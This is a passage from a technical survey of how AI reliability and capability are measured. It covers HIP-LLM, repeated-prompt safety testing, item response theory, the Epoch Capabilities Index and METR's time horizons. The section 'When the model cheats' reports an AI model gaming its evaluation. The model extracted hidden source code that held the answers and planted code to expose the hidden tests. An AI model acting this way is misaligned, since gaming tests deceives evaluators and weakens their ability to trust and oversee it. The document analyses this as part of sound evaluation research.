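Here α sets the initial rate per mile and β its monthly change, so a negative β means the cars are improving. For Waymo, the estimate of β was −0.021, which implies that the rate fell by about 40 per cent over two years. If the monthly counts followed a Poisson distribution, the standard error would be 0.011, and the decline would be almost significant. But the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that of a Poisson distribution. Correcting for this raises the standard error to 0.016, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 70 per cent over two years to a rise of about 30 per cent. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a decline after the same correction, and Zoox showed no trend.

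Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret, because a disengagement is a disputed measure of failure. A cautious test driver may take over when the car would have coped, and a mistake that nobody notices leaves no record. The rate can therefore fall because drivers have become more relaxed. The rate also depends on where the cars drive, since dividing by mileage does not adjust for how difficult the miles are. Suppose a car disengages once per 1,000 miles in cities and once per 10,000 on motorways. If city driving drops from half of its mileage to a tenth, the overall rate falls by about two thirds without any change to the software.

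### Checking estimates against known answers

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tested sampling methods for estimating a language model's accuracy. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to label texts as positive or negative. Their three data sets came with correct labels, so they could calculate the model's true accuracy, which was between 89 and 92 per cent. They then estimated the accuracy from samples of 50 to 800 texts, as if the labels were unknown, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

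The largest data set contained 50,000 film reviews, and the model mislabelled 11 per cent of them. Simple random samples of 200 reviews contained 22 errors on average, while a method that favoured reviews on which the model had low confidence found 79 errors in 200. Uncorrected, that result would give a failure rate of 39.5 per cent, so such methods have to reweight their results, as importance sampling does for conventional software.

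Simple random sampling was still among the most accurate ways to estimate the failure rate. One method that divided the texts into groups found many errors but gave clearly worse estimates. DeepEST, which looks for errors adaptively, found 76 in the film reviews, and its estimates were about as accurate as those of most other methods. With the right method, a tester with a limited budget can therefore find more failures and still get a usable estimate.

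Asgari and colleagues compared their estimates with the true values, but this validates only the sampling, because the data sets stood in for actual use and every text had one correct label. A chatbot's users ask for many kinds of work, and people may disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tried to cover this wider range of work. Their method, HIP-LLM, adapts the standard definition of software reliability, replacing the period of running time with a number of future tasks. If π is the operational profile, the reliability of a language model is

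R(n, π) = P(the model completes n tasks drawn from π without a failure)

A task can include several related prompts, but each task must start in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. If the model succeeds on each task with a known probability θ, then R, the probability that it completes n tasks in a row, is θⁿ. A model that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten in a row.

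In practice, assessors have to estimate θ, and their uncertainty affects the forecast. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tests and the assessor began by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The average value of θ is now 0.892, and using that value alone gives a 0.3 per cent chance of completing 50 tasks in a row. Averaging θ⁵⁰ over all the plausible values gives 1 per cent, because the higher values of θ make long runs of success far more likely.

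HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It assumes that domains are independent, so results in coding say nothing about reasoning. Subdomains within a domain share information. Each has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and a strength ν that describes how closely the subdomains cluster around μ. If a subdomain has C successes in N tests, its estimated success probability for given values of μ and ν is

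(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The prior belief counts as much as ν extra tests. The full method also estimates μ and ν from test results across the domain. It then weights each subdomain's probability by its share of use and adds these up, first for each domain and then for the model.

Because an assessor can rarely justify exact prior beliefs, HIP-LLM accepts ranges and reports the lowest and highest results they allow. The gap between the two shows how much the result depends on prior belief. Suppose an assessor expects a μ between 0.8 and 0.9 and gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 tests. For a subdomain with 12 successes in 20 tests, the formula gives 0.72 to 0.85. With 1,200 successes in 2,000 tests, it gives 0.60 to 0.61.

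The ranges are easy to set wrongly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express the belief that μ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 by letting parameter a range from 8 to 18 and parameter b from 2 to 4. The expected μ is a/(a + b). The method allows a and b to vary separately, so a can be 8 while b is 4. The expected μ is then 0.67, which is much more pessimistic than the assessor's belief.

### What the HIP-LLM experiments found

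The experiments covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each model answered questions from two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level). The researchers had no real usage data, so they assumed each benchmark's share of use was proportional to its size.

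The clearest result concerns the effect of the profile. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2 per cent of the RACE-H questions, while Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90 and 84 per cent. Combining these scores in different proportions gives the following:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o: success on one question | GPT-4o: ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5: success on one question | Sonnet 4.5: ten in a row |
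|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models are almost equally reliable for a user who mostly asks yes-or-no questions, but they differ greatly in reliability for one who mostly asks the harder kind. A single score for GPT-4o would not show that the gap depends on the mix of questions.

Other results in the paper contradict one another. Weighted by the researchers' chosen shares of use, the listed accuracies give an overall success rate of 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 80 or 81 per cent for the other three models. Yet the paper reports rates of 80 to 87 per cent for all four models and ranks GPT-4o second. The prior beliefs in the experiment were too weak to explain the gap.

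The researchers also compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods on simulated data with a true reliability of 0.586. With 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain and the correct profile, a simple model that treats every subdomain separately had an error of 0.008, while HIP-LLM had errors of 0.004 to 0.012, depending on the prior. Using data set sizes instead of the correct profile raised the simple model's error to 0.013, so the profile mattered more than the choice of method.

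With ten times as many tests, HIP-LLM seems to do better in one of three comparisons. In the other two, the reported medians lie outside their own 90 per cent intervals, which is impossible, so the table must contain a mistake. The experiments show how to use HIP-LLM and why the profile matters, but they don't establish that it estimates reliability more accurately than simpler methods. Nobody has yet compared its forecasts with failures in real use.

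### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao, who co-wrote the HIP-LLM paper, concludes more broadly from the same idea that reliability is a property of a language model and its user together. Two people can have quite different experiences with the same highly ranked model because they ask for different things and have different standards for an acceptable answer. An assessor should therefore ask how often a specified group of users will meet a specified kind of failure, rather than how good the model is in general.

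Conventional software has always had this property, as in the examples of the bookshop and the furniture dealer. Zhao argues that the concept stays the same for language models but becomes much harder to model. He lists ten decisions an assessor must make, from the unit of use to the lifetime of the claim, and several are much simpler for a parcel program.

Failure is often a matter of degree. An awkward phrase in an email is less serious than wrong advice about a bill, and refusing to answer may be a failure for one user and proper caution for another. Zhao cites a study of three families of language models by Zhou and colleagues. Models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants overlooked. A score that counts only correct answers can rise while users receive more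 errors they don't notice.

A person or a program also has to judge the answers. Language models used as judges can favour an answer because of its position, length or resemblance to their own writing. As with any test oracle, a judge that misses failures lowers the measured failure rate, so replacing it with a better one can make an unchanged service look less reliable. Zhao therefore wants assessors to record the judge's version separately from the service's.

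Tasks within a conversation also may not be independent, because an early misunderstanding can make later tasks fail. The 35 per cent chance of completing ten tasks in a row assumed independence. If all ten tasks succeed or fail together, the chance is 90 per cent, but the other 10 per cent of users see ten failures each. HIP-LLM examined the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 0.915 to as much as 0.945. Raising the rate doesn't make failures cluster, so it doesn't test the independence assumption.

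The wording of a request matters as well. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, when they changed only the format of the prompt and kept its meaning. An operational profile that records "billing question" as one kind of demand hides this variation. Zhao adds a second distribution, K(x | d), which is the probability that a user expresses demand d as the particular input x. The failure probability for that demand is then

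Σ K(x | d) · F(x)

where F(x) is the probability that the model fails on x. Suppose a service fails on 2 per cent of billing questions written as sentences and 20 per cent of those pasted in as tables. A customer who pastes a table once in 20 questions meets failures 2.9 per cent of the time, and one who does so half the time meets them 11 per cent of the time. To estimate K, an assessor needs to know how people actually write. Generating paraphrases doesn't provide this, because nobody knows how often users would choose each one.

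Finally, the provider may change the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or the filters on its answers, and any of these changes can make earlier test results irrelevant. Zhao's example of a proper claim therefore names one version of a customer-support service and one population of customers. The company accepts the service only if the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. It should not yet accept a service with an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. If the estimate stayed the same, the company would need about 1,400 independent conversations to bring the bound below 2.5 per cent, and it might have to repeat the tests after the next update.

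The numbers in this example are invented, and Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda that nobody has validated. He also warns that it may be impossible to estimate its parts separately from the available data. If the judge makes unknown errors and few people in a user group send feedback, several failure rates may fit the same records.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a fixed prompt has a failure probability. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) measured this probability by sending the same prompts to a model many times. In a first experiment, Gemma 3N E4B, a small model, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It gave an unsafe or otherwise unacceptable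 answer 5.5 per cent of the time even at temperature 0, rising to 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1.0.

The main experiment compared this model with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each risk category. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. In 82 per cent of model-prompt pairs, all three answers were acceptable. Three of the models failed in roughly 7 to 11 per cent of answers, and the fourth in 32 per cent.

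Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some models with similar benchmark scores now had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and the ranking changed. For most prompts, the estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

Repeating prompts helps to identify the unreliable ones. A prompt that fails 5 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent chance of passing three tests in a row, but less than a 1 per cent chance of passing a hundred. If the answers are independent, however, three answers per prompt give the same average failure rate as a hundred, only less precisely, so Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate the risk doesn't follow. If the average rises with more answers, either the answers are not independent or the two calculations count different things.

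The difference in scoring may also explain part of the twofold gap. The benchmark gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a refusal or partial compliance, and 0 for a harmful answer. A model that gives 80 per cent safe answers and 20 per cent refusals scores 0.9, and so does one that gives 90 per cent safe answers and 10 per cent harmful ones. Two models with the same score can therefore have different rates of harmful answers, and repeating the prompts more times would not change this.

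Repeating a prompt also gives little information about other prompts. Suppose a tenth of all prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. A hundred answers to each of 225 prompts then produce 22,500 results, but they estimate the overall failure rate no better than one answer to each prompt would, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Broadwater's prompts also give equal weight to every category of risk, so a rate of 5.5 per cent applies to a selection of dangerous requests, and an ordinary user would encounter a different rate. The experiment measures failure probabilities for particular prompts under particular settings. The paper does not provide the profile of use or the evidence about the accuracy of the judgements that would be needed to turn these probabilities into a reliability figure.

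### Retraining as a repair

HIP-LLM, Zhao's scheme and Broadwater's experiments all assess one version of a model at a time. Pan and colleagues want to apply growth models to successive versions of AI systems. They argue that the established methods still work if engineers reinterpret the main terms:

| Term | Meaning for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Repair | Retraining, a revised policy, or tighter limits on what the system may do |
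| Exposure | Miles, hours of work, or calls to software tools |
| Required function | Correct results, and also sound reasoning, retrieval and use of tools |
| Stress in accelerated tests | Altered queries, unbalanced training data, or planted traps |
| Lifetime of the evidence | Until the model, its documents or its tools change |

Pan and colleagues use a wider definition of the required function, so they count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system recognises a gap in its reasoning and refers the question to a person. This makes sense for a system that will act on its own conclusions, but it makes it harder to judge whether the system has succeeded because, as they point out, the reasoning a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer.

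Retraining is also a less predictable repair than a code change. The Jelinski-Moranda model assumed that each repair removes one fault and leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining can alter an AI model's behaviour on every kind of request. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of requests of type A and 1 per cent of type B, and retraining changes these figures to 1 and 3 per cent. A user who sends 90 per cent type A sees failures fall from 4.6 to 1.2 per cent, while one who sends 90 per cent type B sees them double from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. Littlewood and Verrall's model fits better because it allows a repair to make a program worse, but it would still need a separate record for each profile of use.

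Pan and colleagues propose comparing failures before and after each change, while recording the version of the model, its documents, tools and memory rules. This needs more data than it may seem to. Suppose a system fails 12 times in 3,000 hours before retraining and 5 times in 3,000 hours afterwards. Even if nothing had improved, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Many incident reports can't support even this comparison, because they describe failures but not how much people used the system.

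Pan and colleagues carry out their growth analysis on self-driving cars. For language models, treating retraining as a repair remains a proposal, and the hardest case would be systems that update themselves. They would treat each lasting update as a new repair, after which engineers must qualify the system again. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 failure-free tasks. A system that updates itself every 500 tasks would never complete that many on any one version in normal use, so engineers would have to freeze each version for testing or justify carrying over evidence from the previous one.

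## AI capability as a hidden quantity, 2022 to 2026

Reliability assessors want to know how often a system fails at a given kind of work. Much of the public debate about AI is instead about how difficult the work can become before the system fails. That limit, like failure intensity, is latent, and most evaluators infer it from test results with a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams.

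### Item response theory

An exam mark depends on both the candidate and the questions. Item response theory separates the two by placing each candidate's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope a sets how sharply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, the probability of success is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent when it is two units above, and 27 per cent when it is one unit below.

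Suppose two AI models attempt three tasks many times, with these success rates:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). The log odds on the left are 1, 0 and −1 for model A on the three tasks, and 2, 1 and 0 for model B. With a slope of 1, B is one unit more able than A, and each task is one unit harder than the one before. If the evaluator sets A's ability at 0, B's is 1 and the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1.

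Setting A at 100 and B at 101 would work just as well, because the formula uses only differences. The evaluator could also multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide the slope by ten. All these versions predict the same success rates, so the scale's origin and unit are conventions.

The method can also compare models that took different tests. If A had never attempted task 3 and B had never attempted task 1, their results on task 2 would show that B is one unit ahead, and the formula would predict the missing rates: 27 per cent for A on task 3 and 88 per cent for B on task 1. But the comparison would then depend entirely on task 2. If B had seen the answers to that task in training and scored 88 per cent on it, B would appear to be two units ahead, and the predicted rate for A on task 3 would drop to 12 per cent.

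Real scores don't line up so neatly. If B succeeded on 62 per cent of its attempts at task 3, its lead would be 1 on two tasks and 1.5 on the third. A least-squares fit to the log odds would put the lead at 1.17 and predict 58 per cent for B on task 3. Giving each task its own slope would remove the misfit, but the model would then have six unknowns for six scores and would fit almost any results. A good fit is evidence for the model only when there are many more scores than unknowns.

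### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The authors work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the study. Benchmarks usually become too easy within months or years, and the aim was to join many of them into one long record. The formula keeps the same form:

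score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated C, D and α by least squares, with a small penalty on large values.

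To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The best models' capability rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. The fit used no release dates, so the statistical model did not impose this trend. The steady rise may not mean steady progress, though. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which one more unit always means the same improvement.

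The formula shows why this is hard to answer. Replace C with x = e^C and D with d = e^D, and it becomes

score = x^α / (x^α + d^α)

Every predicted score stays the same. But GPT-4 is now at 5.0 and GPT-5 at 14.2, and the frontier grows by 73 per cent a year instead of by a constant amount. The benchmark scores can't show whether capability grows linearly or exponentially, although the models rank in the same order on both scales.

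Ho and colleagues checked their scores in several ways. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average, but these were the scores that it had been fitted to. A better test used time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, which METR measures separately. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models, then predicted the rest. The line explained 85 per cent of the variation, against a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The fitted relation is

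time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. They chose the held-out models at random, so most had both older and newer models in the fitted group. The test shows that the score can fill gaps between known models, which is easier than forecasting. Both quantities also rose over the same years, so some of the agreement would appear even if they measured different things.

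To make a forecast, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, a date they chose because it was the hardest case. Models from the following year scored slightly above this forecast. They attribute the difference to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also extended the later trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for that score. This is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so they seem to be counting all 24 hours of every day in a week.

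They also tested whether they could use the score to detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. On the real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024.

METR used such estimates as evidence in a November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison is meaningful only if a unit at the top of the scale equals a unit lower down, the assumption Lewis disputes. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic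 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### One ability or several

A single number can't show that one model is better than another at coding but worse at reading images. Ho and colleagues found this pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

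They also cite an analysis by Burnham, who found that two combinations of benchmark scores explained most of the variation between models. The first was close to a general capability score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The large first factor is good evidence that one number predicts many scores, but weaker evidence for a single underlying ability. If developers improve coding and vision every year by separate means, newer models will score higher on both, and the scores will be correlated even without a shared ability. That correlation could weaken later if developers put their effort into only one of them.

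*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the ADeLe (annotated demand levels) battery as containing 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question has rubric-based ratings on 18 scales, one for each kind of demand, which cover knowledge and different cognitive skills and run from 0 to above 5. For example, a question might require a lot of specialist knowledge and almost no calculation. An evaluator can use the ratings to see whether a model's failures concentrate on questions with a high demand of one kind.

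ADeLe's levels come from the rubric, so they stay fixed when new models arrive, whereas a benchmark's difficulty in the Epoch index comes from the scores and can change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced ADeLe, also describes a predictor that uses a question's demand levels to estimate whether a model will answer it correctly. The paper claims that the predictor has high predictive power even on tasks and benchmarks that are new to it. The rubric doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, though, because the step from level 2 to level 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

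Success rates on real work also suggest that AI capability consists of several abilities. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own staff, AI agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tried to measure capability in a unit people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, since the AI is usually several times faster than the humans.

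The calculation begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. If t is the human time, METR fits the curve

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR measures the difficulty with a stopwatch instead of estimating it from the AI's results. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

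h · (1/4)^(1/β)

On the original task suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Together these imply a β of 0.58. The curve then predicts success on 96 per cent of one-minute tasks, 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

A 50 per cent success rate can be an average over some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

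### How the estimates changed

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take humans eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others.

Two months later, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) described a mistake in the fitting: a penalty on large values of β had made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so few results show where its curve should cross 50 per cent, and flattening the curve moves that point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

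The same analysis found larger sensitivities, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR changed all of the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, which can only improve its record, yet the estimated horizon dropped to 9 hours. Under the logistic model, success on very short tasks is nearly certain, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. Without them the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

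Contamination is another concern, since about 15 per cent of the tasks are public and a developer might train on them. Most models had similar horizons with and without the public tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when they were excluded, mainly because it had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the drop more likely shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

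The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by chance. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36 per cent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

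Most of these changes lower the recent estimates but leave them within the published intervals. METR also tested the alternative curves by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. A version in which all AI models share one slope gave the best predictions.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that version's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with a much smaller improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.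 Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version did. They did not dispute the exponential trend, which comes from plotting the horizons against the models' release dates. The fit itself does not use those dates.

### When the model cheats

The largest uncertainty so far came from scoring. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

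| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of 24, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. None of the treatments is clearly right, because an attempt that cheats doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon.

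METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models. A model whose capability broke sharply from the trend would be hard to recognise this way.

By then the suite also had few difficult tasks left, and METR (2026) had called it nearly saturated in a progress report for February. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

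METR released a new version in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it as evidence that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR's researchers found no use for the new evaluations that AI models designed for them, and the models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

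### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The time horizon is a summary of results and doesn't explain why long tasks are harder. Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, the probability of success on a task of length t is

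P = 2^(−t/h)

The agent then has a half-life, h, which is also its 50 per cent horizon. The formula is the same as for a program with constant failure intensity, except that human working time replaces running time. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1.25), so the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon for every model.

For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, making the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon 0.09. This is strong evidence against the prediction but not decisive alone, because the 27 minutes comes from METR's fitted curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80 per cent horizon or reduce the 50 per cent horizon by a third. Both changes together would bring the ratio close to 0.29.

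Other analysts fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate (the risk of failure per unit of work) to rise or fall during a task, and concluded that it falls. By 2026 Ord agreed, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Ruiqi Zhao, a different Zhao from the one who studied reliability for particular users, quotes him in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) and argues that the new conclusion doesn't follow either.

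Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make a constant risk of failure look like one that falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80 per cent on 40-minute tasks and 50 per cent on 3-hour tasks, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.22. The risk is constant on each task, but most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ruiqi Zhao proves that whenever METR's β is 1 or less, which means a ratio of a quarter or less, a mixture of constant risks could have produced the curve. Risks that rise or fall within each task could also have produced it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but it does not establish whether each task has its own.

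Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during the task. If it does, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task of length t should equal the chance of succeeding once on a task of length 2t, because the total risk is the same. If the average risk falls during a task, the matching length for a single success is at least 2t, and if the risk rises, the matching length is at most 2t.

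When Ruiqi Zhao compared attempts from different batches in METR's original data, the factor was below two for all five frontier models. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Taken at face value, the original data suggest that the risk of failure rises as the agent works, the opposite of what Ord had come to believe. This inference assumes that attempts in different batches are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. The data can't verify these assumptions. A low factor could also mean that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao thinks only experiments on the same task at several lengths could distinguish between these explanations.

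### Benchmark horizons and real work

The strongest argument for time horizons is how well they predict success across the whole range of models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and argues that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. Most people also find a figure in hours more meaningful than a capability score of 2.65.

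Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and later models provide a rough test of that trend. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Starting from o3, doubling every seven months would give about 5 hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 10. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that month, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The faster trend came closer, but the interval doesn't exclude the slower one, and the task suite had changed in the meantime.

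Critics mostly dispute what the horizon measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of human professionals too small and biased to say much about real work. METR had itself noted that its tasks are easier than ordinary jobs because a program can score them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. It also found that performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The sample was small partly because of cost. In a comment published with *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's paper explained that they had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

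METR agrees that the horizon applies only to the kinds of task used to measure it. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee, who lacks the background knowledge of experienced staff, could do in two hours.

In OpenAI's figures for real research, the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can handle in practice, and that the overestimate is growing.

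The first part of this argument looks sound. If the two groups of tasks average 3 and 6 hours, METR's formula gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on METR's suite was 11.3 hours in June, even when every detected cheat was counted as a failure. The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers chose which tasks to give the agents.

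Whether the gap is widening depends on the chosen success rate. In this calculation, the 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace of METR's chart. Naam bases the claim of much slower growth on the 80 per cent horizon. On the same curves, that horizon rose only from 13 to 17 minutes. But both values are far below the shortest tasks in the data, and two success rates are not enough to check the curve's shape there.

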